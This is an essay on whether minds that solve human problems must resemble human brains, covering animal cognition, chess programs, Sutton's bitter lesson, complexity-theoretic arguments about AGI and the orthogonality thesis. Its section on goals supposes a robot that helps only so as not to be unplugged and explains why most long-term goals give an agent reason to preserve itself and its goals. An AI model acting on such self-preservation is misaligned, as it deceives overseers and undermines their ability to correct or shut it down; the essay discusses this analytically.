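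The crow family also does well on memory. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays hide peanuts and wax worms. The jays prefer the worms, but worms rot and peanuts keep. Four hours later, the jays looked mainly where they had hidden the worms. After about five days, jays that had learned that worms rot looked for the peanuts instead. They apparently remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. Great apes passed a similar test, in which they preferred frozen juice to a grape until enough time had passed for the juice to melt.

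As for tools, a New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Some orangutans have also made hooks from wire. (Researchers later found that New Caledonian crows regularly bend their tools in the wild, so Betty may have been adapting a habit rather than inventing a method.)

These results show that the animals solve some of the same problems, but not that they use the same procedure. In 2018 Johan Lind simulated a simple learner that attaches value to objects and actions that have led to rewards. The simulation reproduced much of the planning behaviour of both ravens and apes. The learner takes the tool because it has learned to value it, without imagining the next day. Ravens and apes might both work this way, they might both imagine the future, or one species might imagine the future while the other does not.

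Bird and mammal brains look different. A mammal's neocortex has six layers, while the comparable part of a bird's forebrain consists mainly of clusters of neurons (*Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs*). Both belong to a larger region called the pallium. Researchers still disagree about which parts of the pallium correspond in mammals, birds and reptiles (*Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*).

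Three studies from 2025 compared the cells themselves. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found that the neurons in comparable sensory circuits formed at different times and in different regions in the embryos of chickens, geckos and mice, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues catalogued the cells of the chicken pallium and found that most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, had counterparts in mammals and reptiles. Excitatory neurons, which activate others, had diverged much more, except in the region that corresponds to the hippocampus. Nikolai Hecker and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of cell. But some of the chickens' excitatory neurons closely resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

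Chickens aren't known for planning, so these studies reveal more about what birds and mammals inherited than about what makes ravens and apes clever. Birds and mammals have similar inhibitory cells because of shared ancestry, but their brains are laid out differently. The circuits that connect the cells may have converged. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, traced the connections between two visual regions in pigeons. Signals passed in both directions but mainly in one, rather as they do between stages of the mammalian visual system. Birds therefore show that good vision and flexible behaviour don't require a six-layered cortex, though they may still require circuits of this general kind.

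### The octopus

The octopus is a far more distant relative. Its last common ancestor with vertebrates probably lived more than 550 million years ago and was a small, worm-like animal. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, and roughly two thirds of them are in its arms, which can control much of their own movement. Octopuses can learn to tell shapes apart and to open jars, and some carry halves of coconut shells to hide in later. These abilities overlap with those of crows and apes, especially in learning and perhaps in using tools. But there is much less evidence that octopuses plan for a particular task hours ahead.

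Putnam himself pointed out that octopus and human eyes have virtually identical structures, although they evolved from different kinds of cells. He took this to show that it was just possible that separate evolution would always lead to the same physical basis for pain. The philosopher Mark Couch has since stressed that the eyes contain different pigments, have different retinas and focus in different ways, so they respond to different light and at different speeds. Octopus and human eyes therefore converged in their general structure but not in these details.

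Some of the molecules involved in memory also match across very different animals. The philosopher John Bickle cites research showing that the same chain of signalling molecules helps turn short-term memories into lasting ones in fruit flies, mice and sea slugs (molluscs, like the octopus). Researchers have altered one protein in this chain to breed animals that have normal short-term memory but can't form long-term memories. Bickle expects such molecules to change little during evolution, because cells use them for so many other purposes that most changes would be harmful. Aizawa replies that the proteins still vary from species to species.

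Even if Bickle is right, this match is poor evidence for the narrowing claim, because the animals probably inherited the molecules from a common ancestor rather than evolving them independently. The octopus's memory centre may be more informative. In 2003 Binyamin Hochner and colleagues found that its connections grow stronger with use, much as those in the mammalian hippocampus do, but without the receptor that the best-known form of this process in mammals depends on. The two lineages seem to share a way of storing memories but use different chemistry to do it.

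### Accidents of history

Cao and Yamins distinguish four ways in which evolution might have solved a problem:

| Scenario | Solutions that would work | What evolution produced |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | One kind, by one evolutionary path | That kind, once |
| Convergent | One kind, by several paths | That kind, in distant lineages |
| Contingent | Several kinds | Only one of them |
| Multiple | Several kinds | Several of them |

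They would expect an artificial network that solves the problem to resemble the brain in the first two scenarios but not in the last two. Observing existing animals is not enough to tell the unique scenario from the contingent one, because in both, every animal that solves the problem does so in the same way.

Ravens can plan without the layered neocortex that all mammals have. A biologist who had studied thousands of mammal species and no birds might well conclude that planning requires layers, since every species had them and the cleverest had a great deal of neocortex. But mammals inherited the neocortex from one ancestor, so all those species amount to a single case. If the ancestors of birds had died out, the biologist would have had the same evidence and still been wrong.

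A solution can survive for a long time without being the only one that works. Cao and Yamins note that biologists usually take a structure that has hardly changed as a sign of strong selection, but that a lineage may also keep a structure because its genes and development make alternatives hard to reach. An embryo can't easily replace its whole forebrain with a different design, even if that design would work just as well in the adult.

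Cao and Yamins suggest using artificial networks to tell these scenarios apart. Researchers can't rerun the evolution of mammals, but they can retrain a network with a different task or layout and see whether the result changes. This is a good way to test whether a particular constraint produces a particular feature. It can't show that no other solution exists, because researchers choose which kinds of network to try.

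### One species for the whole list

No other known species solves the full range of problems that people solve. Crows, apes and octopuses don't do algebra, write laws or build on centuries of recorded knowledge, and no nonhuman animal has learned a human language with anything like its full grammar. Neuroscientists therefore have only one example to study, the human brain. However closely they study it, they can't tell from it alone whether solving all these problems requires that kind of brain or evolution just happened to produce it.

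Animals can still provide evidence about some of the problems that human intelligence solves, though convergence and variety among them aren't equally strong evidence. If planning requires a certain kind of circuit, then every mind that solves all the human problems must have that circuit, because every such mind can plan. If crows and apes evolved the circuit independently, that makes it more likely that planning requires it.

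Even if crows and apes plan in different ways, that doesn't show that human-level minds could work in different ways. A crow can plan without a layered cortex, but a brain might need one to learn grammar as well. Or perhaps a larger brain of the same kind as a crow's could learn grammar easily, and birds haven't learned it because they never needed to.

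## Does knowing the human solution limit what engineers can build?

Engineers can try designs that evolution never did. They can also try to copy the human design, the only one known to solve the full range of human problems. If they learned how people solve a problem, they could build a machine that solves it the same way, which would expand the set of minds they can build.

Suppose engineers know three ways to build a robot that clears cups from a table, and neuroscientists discover a fourth by studying people. The engineers can now build four kinds of robot, and the three old designs work as well as before. The discovery doesn't remove any options even when money is limited. If the human method costs £1 million to develop and each of the others costs £100 million, a company with £10 million can build only the human design, but before the discovery it couldn't build any.

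The human solution limits engineers only if every alternative fails or needs too many resources, and studying people can't establish that. As van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) note in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, there are many procedures for putting a list in order. Finding out how a librarian sorts books teaches us one of these procedures, but it doesn't show that the others wouldn't work.

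How much engineers need the human design depends partly on whether efficient methods for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, as in physics, or are a large collection of special tricks. Engineers might discover simple principles without looking at a brain, but they may have to copy special tricks from it, because repeating evolution's search would take too much computation. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), who pose this question in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, thought the evidence weakly favoured simple principles. For example, larger brains tend to go with greater intelligence, both among people and across species, which suggests that more of the same structure helps. Language models also improve with size, which suggests the same.

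*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, defends an extreme version of the opposite view. It conjectures that designing a general intelligence from scratch would take more computation than anyone could realistically have, and that evolution succeeded only through extreme luck. People could then build one only by reverse engineering the brain. They might improve the parts that evolved gradually, but they would have to copy the part that evolution found by luck. If this were right, the human solution would determine most of what engineers could build. But the post supports the conjecture with loose analogies to known hard problems rather than a proof.

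### Inspiration and template

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". One reason for the danger is that evolution can't plan. Suppose an eye needs a retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each depends on a gene that 20 per cent of a population carries independently. Only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Evolution therefore has to spread the parts one at a time, and each has to be useful before the next arrives. An engineer can add all five at once. The human design may contain many features that exist only because evolution couldn't add several parts together.

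Yudkowsky also warned against the opposite mistake of dropping a part of the human design because it looks irrelevant and putting nothing in its place. He sees intelligence as a system of parts that depend on one another, like the organs of a body, so removing one can stop the whole system from working, as removing the heart would. Some parts also have functions that aren't obvious. Yudkowsky cites evidence that the brain area that recognises faces also helps people become expert at telling apart other things that look alike. An engineer who left it out because the machine would never meet people might build one that can't distinguish two similar cups.

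Yudkowsky's main example is the senses. Early AI researchers assumed that general intelligence didn't need them, and their programs failed. He admits that this proves little, since researchers had also failed to build intelligence without two legs. The important question is whether anyone can say what the senses contribute, because an engineer who knows that can look for a simpler part that contributes the same thing.

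This seems right, and it implies that engineers have to reproduce a part's function but not the part itself. Later evidence supports both the warning and this freedom. Language models that had learned only from text could converse and write programs. But most of the people who wrote the text could see and hear, so it may have supplied much of what the senses would have, in a form very different from an eye or an ear.

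### Human problems and human limits

Some features of human thought exist because a problem requires them, and others because of human limitations. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that three limitations explain much of what seems distinctive about human intelligence: people have limited time to learn, limited computation in a single brain, and no way to copy what they know directly into another brain.

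People have to learn quickly because their time is limited. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger wouldn't have survived, and even a long life contains less than a million hours of experience. A machine can learn from far more data. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Griffiths calculates that a person speaking 150 words a minute without a break would need more than 5,000 years to say that many words. To learn from much less, people need good inductive biases, which are all the influences on a learner's conclusions other than the data. Griffiths suggests that evolution supplied some of them, much as training on a large dataset prepares a network for a later task.

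Limited communication between people helps explain teaching, writing and perhaps language. A machine can copy everything it has learned to another machine, so machines might share knowledge without explaining anything.

Limited computation is the most interesting case, because machines have limits too. Griffiths argues that people divide problems into subgoals because they can't plan all the way to the end, and that a machine with enough computation wouldn't have to. He compares ways of solving a Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves, with subgoals such as finishing one side, and their methods fit in a short booklet. The shortest solution never takes more than 20 moves, but Griffiths describes these solutions as a gigantic lookup table with little structure. (The cube has about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> positions, so in practice programs combine much smaller tables with search.)

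No machine has enough computation to solve larger problems without short cuts. Suppose a plan has 100 steps with 30 options at each. A machine that compared every complete plan would have to consider about 10<sup>148</sup> plans. If it already knew ten good subgoals, each ten steps apart, it would have to consider only about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> ten-step sequences. So the particular subgoals people choose may reflect the size of a human brain, but any physically possible machine would probably need something like subgoals.

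Engineers can use Griffiths's argument to judge which human features to expect in a machine. A machine that has to learn from a few examples, as when it adapts to a new user, may need strong inductive biases as people do, but one with plentiful data may not. The human solution is therefore much more informative about machines that share human limits than about other machines.

### Chess

People had studied chess for centuries before anyone wrote a chess program, so chess is a good test of whether knowing the human solution matters. Mikhail Botvinnik, a world champion and engineer, worked for years on a program meant to choose moves as a master does, by considering only a few promising lines. It solved some difficult positions but never became a strong player. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its designers had built in a good deal of human chess knowledge to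 judge positions, but it examined about 200 million of them a second, which no person could do.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned without human games, starting with the rules and improving by playing against itself. Its neural network picked out the moves most worth examining, so it examined only about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program. AlphaZero's method is therefore closer to a human one than Deep Blue's was, but it is still a long way from it, because a person examines far fewer positions.

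In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero's network had learned concepts that human players use, such as which side has the more valuable pieces and how much danger a king is in. For each concept, they looked for a simple formula that could calculate it from the network's internal activity. They found good formulas for many concepts, and the formulas generally worked better as training went on. This is better evidence for the narrowing claim than a similar result for a language model would be, because AlphaZero had never seen a human game. It suggests that chess itself favours these concepts. But the formulas show only that the network contained the information, not that it used the information as a person would.

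AlphaZero also learned differently from humans. Early human masters nearly always opened with the same first move, and later generations added others. AlphaZero began by trying many openings and gradually settled on a few.

In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues reported a search for chess concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They looked in its internal activity for patterns linked to its choice of one line of play over another, and kept those that another network could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles, on which all four did better. The sample was small and practice might explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that people can learn at least some of these concepts and had simply not discovered them.

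In chess, knowing the human solution didn't restrict engineers, and copying it helped them less than Botvinnik had hoped. A defender of the narrowing claim can reply that chess is a small problem with fixed rules, which should allow many solutions. The shared concepts also fit a moderate version of the claim, in which different players must notice some of the same things but can use them differently.

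### Sutton's bitter lesson

In 2019 Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn from reward, argued in a short essay that chess was typical of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but then progress slows. Meanwhile computing power gets cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it, either search or learning, overtakes the program. Sutton gave Go, speech recognition and computer vision as further examples, and called the pattern a bitter lesson because researchers didn't want to accept it.

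Griffiths suggests that the pattern arises because a company can usually buy more data for a machine, which is often easier than working out the right inductive biases and building them in. People can't get much more data in a lifetime, so they depend on good biases. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, an essay by an AI researcher, also says that building directly on knowledge of the brain hasn't generally been the most effective approach. It describes cognitive science as more useful for its methods, such as designing good experiments and reducing a complex phenomenon to its essentials.

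Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days. He pointed out that the successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in a different place. The networks that transformed computer vision, for example, apply the same filters across the whole picture, because their designers knew that a cup is still a cup when it moves to the left. Brooks also objected to the enormous amounts of data and energy these systems need, and doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper at the same rate.

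Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, also replied to Sutton, arguing that a general method needs little built-in knowledge when data are plentiful and much more when they are scarce. Chess and Go favour Sutton's argument because a program that knows the rules can generate as many games as it needs. A robot can't drop a million real cups to learn how they break, although a good simulation might provide the data instead.

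Both replies seem right about current systems, but they limit Sutton's argument more than they refute it. Built-in knowledge can be valuable for a long time and still eventually lose its advantage if more data or better simulations become available. The kind of human knowledge also matters. Botvinnik tried to copy how a master consciously chooses a move. Neural network designers borrowed a much more general idea from the brain, that many simple connected units can learn by adjusting their connections. Sutton's examples count against the first kind of copying more than the second.

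His argument also weakens the narrowing claim in one way and supports it in another. If he is right, engineers have less reason to copy human methods, so machines need not become more like people. But engineers who take his advice will concentrate on a few general methods that make good use of computing power, so their machines may resemble each other.

### Why the machines people build are alike

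Engineers can end up building similar machines even when many kinds of mind are possible. One reason is that most developers of language models train them on human writing. It is plentiful and easy to collect, and it records more about how to think through a problem than any other source.

Jacob Cannell, an entrepreneur who writes about AI and the brain, calls this distillation. In machine learning, distillation means training one system to imitate another by using the other's outputs, as when a company trains a small network on a large one's answers. Cannell argues that human writing is the output of human minds, so training on it partly distils those minds. He concludes that it doesn't matter how wide the space of possible minds is, because engineers are aiming at the small human region of it rather than choosing at random. As evidence, he points to weaknesses that language models share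 with people, such as trouble multiplying large numbers and susceptibility to flattery.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the size of the space alone that the first human-level AI will be utterly unlike a person. But distillation copies outputs, and systems with similar outputs can work differently inside. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the school method of addition but used a different one. Trouble with multiplication is also weak evidence of copying, since multiplying large numbers in a few steps without writing anything down is hard for any system.

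How far human data narrow the kinds of AI that get built also depends on whether developers keep relying on them. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games. In one experiment, DeepMind trained the same kind of network both ways. The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network played better within a day.

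Something similar can happen when developers train a language model further by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics or programming. A computer can check the answer, and the reward doesn't depend on whether a person would have reached it that way. Such a model still starts from human writing, so it may keep many human habits, but it has less reason to keep those that don't help. (Whether human writing also gives a machine human goals is a separate question.)

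Hardware is another reason that AI designs are similar. The chips that most developers use are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, so a design that mainly does this is cheap to train. Transformers suit these chips because they can process many words of a text at the same time. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" to describe how an idea can succeed because it suits the available machines, even if another idea would work better on machines that nobody has built. Neural networks did much better once researchers began to run them on chips designed for computer games.

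Researchers also copy what already works. Yudkowsky noticed that search trees and neural networks had spread partly because anyone could use them without first building something else. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, which could revise its own rules of thumb, had impressive results, but later researchers hardly reused its ideas. Yudkowsky guesses this was because its code wasn't public and its design was too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon.

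Copying can make a field uniform even when the alternatives are just as good. Suppose two designs work equally well and one laboratory uses each. Every new laboratory picks an existing laboratory at random and copies its design. Once there are many laboratories, there is a one in five chance that more than 90 per cent of them use the same design. If 100 laboratories each chose a design by tossing a coin instead, this would almost never happen. So the fact that most developers use transformers is only weak evidence that nothing else would work.

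An early lead can also make the alternatives more expensive. As more people use a design, engineers write better software for it, students learn it, and manufacturers adapt their chips to it. An alternative then has to be much better to be worth trying. This narrows what people can build on a given budget, but the limit comes from the design's early lead rather than from the problem it solves.

### What Byrnes accepts and rejects

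Cannell also makes a stronger claim, that there may be only one practical way to build a general intelligence and that the brain already uses it. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on AI that resembles the brain, agrees with part of this in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022). He separates the learning algorithm, which is the procedure that changes a system in response to experience, from the trained model, which is what the system becomes as a result, including its knowledge and habits.

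Byrnes is close to Cannell's view that there is a single natural solution for learning algorithms. He accepts that many others are possible, such as one that repeats the whole of animal evolution, but thinks they are wildly impractical. He thinks the range of possible trained models, however, is enormous. A person raised in Lima and another raised in Oslo may learn in the same way but end up knowing different languages and people, and a machine's experience and rewards could differ from theirs far more than theirs differ from each other.

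Byrnes supports his view of algorithms with examples of methods that were discovered more than once. Mathematicians invented the fast Fourier transform, an efficient way to split a signal into its frequencies, more or less independently several times. AI researchers have also developed methods and later learned that the brain arguably uses something similar. Examples include temporal difference learning, in which a system improves its predictions of reward by comparing each prediction with the next, and learning by predicting sensory input. He is more cautious about the general resemblance between neural networks and brains, since researchers took those ideas from neuroscience.

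But Byrnes rejects one of Cannell's main arguments. Cannell believes that the brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency, and infers that an efficient machine would have to resemble it. Byrnes takes no firm position on how efficient the brain is, but asks why a completely different algorithm couldn't come equally close to the same limits. This objection is sound. Two cars with different engines, for example, can both use nearly as little fuel as physics allows.

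Cannell also expects today's networks to be very similar to the brain, while Byrnes expects larger differences. Cannell thinks ideas are easier to come by than the hardware needed to test them, but Byrnes thinks good ideas often arrive late. For example, Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a method for combining uncertain evidence, in 1982, and Byrnes sees no obvious reason why nobody had published it in 1962. If Byrnes is right, a shortage of ideas limits the kinds of minds engineers can build, and a discovery about the brain could expand that range considerably.

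Byrnes expects researchers on broadly brain-like paths to succeed, and everyone else to fail or gradually move towards those paths. Language models have become far more capable since he wrote this, which is evidence against his prediction unless they are broadly brain-like themselves. It is hard to tell whether they are without a definition of the term. His examples support the more modest conclusion that researchers sometimes reach the same algorithm because it is a natural solution to a well-defined problem. It is unclear whether learning everything a person can learn is such a problem.

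### Is learning to behave like people intractable?

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the most popular way to build human-level AI can't work in practice. They present a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning roughly that the computation needed grows too fast as the problem gets larger. If they're right, far fewer kinds of minds could be built than AI companies suppose, and systems trained on human data would be only "decoys".

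The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data. She can sample as many pairs as she likes, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program, no longer than a given limit K, whose behaviour is slightly more human-like than chance. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B<sub>s</sub> is the set that people might show in situation s, her program A has to satisfy

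probability that A(s) is in B<sub>s</sub> ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n).

|B| is the number of behaviours in B, and n is the length of the description of a situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Suppose people might show ten of 1,000 possible behaviours. Guessing at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time, so the program has to do only a little better than that. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

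The proof compares her task with an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples that each pair a string of binary digits with a single digit, and is guaranteed that either a short, efficient program predicts the single digit perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. The solver must decide which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is as hard as a large class of problems that most experts consider intractable.

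Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for her task. Van Rooij and colleagues give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were situations and behaviours. They run the method many times and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If any of the programs clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist, and if none does, one almost certainly doesn't. A fast method for Dr Ingenia's task would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if no fast method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, she can't have one.

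Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, finds that the proof is flawed because it starts with human behaviour but then requires the learning method to work on any examples, including the artificial ones in Perfect-vs-Chance. A method could fail on those and still learn human behaviour well. Similarly, a proof that no locksmith can open every possible lock doesn't show that no locksmith can open a particular front door.

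Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. For instance, chess players follow the rules of chess, and the pictures people see contain edges, surfaces and objects. Guerzhoy also points out that replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet" would not change the mathematics. The proof would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but neural networks have been doing it since 2012.

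One might try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that nobody could learn. People can follow complicated procedures with pencil and paper, and some procedures are very hard to infer from their results. Guerzhoy replies that inferring them may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. Some cases would also be irrelevant, such as predicting messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key. Nobody can learn to do this, but a machine doesn't need that ability to match a person who doesn't have the key either.

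Any repair would also have to deal with inductive biases. Even if a blind search for human-like programs is hopeless, a learner that starts with the right biases may succeed. Such biases arguably exist, since children learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved engineers can't find the right biases.

These objections seem decisive against the proof as a result about human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues answer a different objection, that AI systems already seem human-like, by arguing that rigorous tests expose large differences and that the systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations. Present systems do differ from people in many ways. But a system only has to do slightly better than chance to meet the theorem's standard, and language models predict what people write far better than chance. The theorem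 concerns what happens as situations become ever more complex, so no finite test can refute it. For the same reason, it can't show that the task is infeasible at the level of complexity that people deal with. A commenter on *Computation complexity of AGI design* similarly notes that a problem can be intractable in general and still be easy in all but extremely large cases.

The proof also depends on an assumption that nobody has proved. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, states the assumptions behind arguments of this kind as P ≠ NP and NP ⊄ BPP. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of a row of switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving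 up to three switches. P contains the problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time. BPP is similar but allows the computer to make random choices and occasionally give a wrong answer. Dr Ingenia's method samples data at random, so the proof needs NP ⊄ BPP, the assumption that some problems in NP can't be solved in polynomial time even with random choices.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of switches. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), reports that the result came with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic (2026) posted a separate refutation, *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The 2<sup>o(n)</sup> means that the number of steps grows more slowly than the hypothesis required,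 but this doesn't make it polynomial. For example, a hypothetical method that needed 2<sup>√n</sup> steps for n switches would take about 10<sup>30</sup> steps for 10,000 switches. This is far fewer than 2<sup>10,000</sup>, but 2<sup>√n</sup> still eventually grows faster than any fixed power of n. P versus NP remains open, and so does the assumption that van Rooij and colleagues need.

The refutation therefore doesn't affect van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, but it weakens one interpretation of it. They write that scaling up to human-level complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of resources. NP ⊄ BPP implies only that the resources needed in the worst case grow faster than any fixed power of the input size, which could be much slower than exponential growth. Someone could have used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that the growth is exponential, but the refutation removes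 that support.

Guerzhoy's later paper argues from evolution that if physical processes produced people, and producing human-level minds is intractable, then either an assumption such as P ≠ NP is false or Earth was extraordinarily lucky. This is a good objection to the view that making such minds is intractable by any method, though the forum post accepts that view by appealing to luck. The objection applies less directly to van Rooij and colleagues' argument, since evolution didn't work by learning from samples of human behaviour.

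Even a successful proof about Dr Ingenia's task would leave other routes open, because her program has to do what people do, and a machine as able as a person doesn't always have to act like one. AlphaZero never had to predict a human move, and engineers could train it because the rules of chess determine who has won. But many human problems have no such clear test of success, and for those, examples of what people do may be engineers' best guide.

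## What can still differ between minds that solve every human problem?

Suppose several laboratories build machines that pass a separate test for every human ability. These machines might still have different goals, behave differently in situations that no test covers, and surpass people by different amounts. Some might be conscious and others not. Having to pass every test would limit some of these differences more than others.

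### Goals

Two robots could pass the same test of fetching a cup, one because it wants to help and the other because it wants to keep running and has worked out that people unplug unhelpful robots. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argued for a general version of this point, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends. The skill that gets a cup across a city could therefore equally serve an agent whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

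Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. An agent might also discard part of its goals if that part is unlikely to matter enough to justify the resources needed to store it. These exceptions rule out little at the human level, since human minds can hold very complicated goals.

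A more serious objection is that an intelligent enough agent would discover what is worth wanting, and would then want it. The objection would fail if David Hume was right that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, but Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. Even if moral beliefs do motivate, a strong enough desire for something else could outweigh them, or an agent could be very good at planning without ever forming moral beliefs. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. That preference may be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning.

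This answer depends partly on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence. A list of everything people can do might include moral reasoning, so a machine that couldn't follow a moral argument would fail. But people often know what they ought to do and don't do it. A test of moral reasoning requires the machine to reach good answers, and the dispute is over whether reaching them also makes an agent care.

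Solving human problems may limit an agent's intermediate goals more than its final ones. Bostrom points out that almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to stay in existence and to keep its present goals, because otherwise it won't pursue them. Planning years ahead is a human problem, and a mind that solves it will probably notice these reasons. So minds with very different final goals might behave alike in some ways. Exceptions include an agent whose goals all concern the next few hours, or one that wants above all to let people switch it off.

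### Yudkowsky, Pope and the minds that training can reach

Yudkowsky pictures humanity as a dot in a huge sphere of possible minds to warn against assuming that an AI will share human motives, and Bostrom draws a similar picture. The size of this space supports the claim that an AI need not have human goals, but not the claim that it probably won't, because, as Cannell pointed out, engineers don't choose minds at random. The size is also a reason for hope, since, as Arbital notes, even if most minds have some property people dislike, a special design may still lack it.

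Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in more detail in 2023. He argued that the sphere is misleading because real high-dimensional data almost never fill the space available to them. They cluster in thin sheets and strands separated by enormous gaps, and he expects the powerful minds that people could soon build to do the same. In his view, few learning processes work well, and evolution and AI researchers both arrived at prediction combined with a smaller amount of learning from reward. Most available training data also come from human writing. He thinks minds have little room to differ once the learning process and the data are fixed.

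As evidence, Pope cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers, although the network had nearly 30 million. This supports less than he needs, because the researchers found the 40 directions those numbers control by first recording part of an ordinary training run. The experiment therefore shows that one run stays close to a small region, not that all successful runs share it. Forty numbers also allow a great deal of variety, since even ten settings that made a difference for each would give 10<sup>40</sup> combinations.

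Pope and Yudkowsky are also partly talking about different sets of minds. Pope's claim is about minds that could be built in the near future, while the sphere contains every possible mind, so the sphere can be enormous even if the part that can soon be built is small. They still disagree about which set should guide people's expectations. Pope's set is better for predicting the next few years of AI, although his estimate of its size is uncertain.

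The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, tries to extend orthogonality to minds that people can build. He argues that agents with superhuman intelligence and essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe, and then that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with any goal. That would follow easily if an AI were a planning program that accepted any goal, as a satellite navigator accepts any address, but today's developers have no separate place to enter a goal. A network acquires its goals and abilities from the same training, and Pope argues that a goal is easier to instil when developers have many examples of people pursuing it. On this view, helpfulness would be easier to instil than a lifelong devotion to counting sand, of which there are almost no examples. Bostrom himself says that orthogonality is a claim about what is logically possible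 and doesn't imply that any particular goal would be easy to build in.

Even if Pope is right that few designs are within reach, the AIs built from them may have different goals. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents about how a model should behave, then trained them further to behave well. Models given identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. This supports Pope's view that data matter more than the details of the learning process, but it also means that AIs with similar designs can have different goals.

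Some researchers have become less worried about AI goals because language models learn from people. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work on AI safety, as saying that models now understand human values "fairly innately", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that they inherit many humanlike motivations. Only Garriga-Alonso's claim is about an ability. People predict what others will value all the time, so any mind that matches us must be able to do it too. The humanlike motives, if models do inherit them, come from human writing, and a machine that learned to understand people in some other way might not have them.

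### Getting on with other people

Living with other people is one item on the list that may seem to determine a mind's values. It involves comforting friends, settling quarrels and keeping the trust of colleagues. Burnell and colleagues include social cognition among their ten faculties, and it would be odd to call a machine as able as a person if it couldn't do these things.

Much of this requires only prediction. To comfort a friend, you have to know what will make them feel better, and a skilled con artist may know that as well as anyone. In 1996 the psychologist James Blair and colleagues tested how well psychopathic offenders, who are notable for their lack of concern for others, understood other people's thoughts. The psychopathic offenders did about as well as other offenders. This is fairly good evidence that even human brains can understand what others think without caring about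 them. It isn't conclusive, because reading a short story and explaining what a character thinks is much easier than keeping a friend for twenty years.

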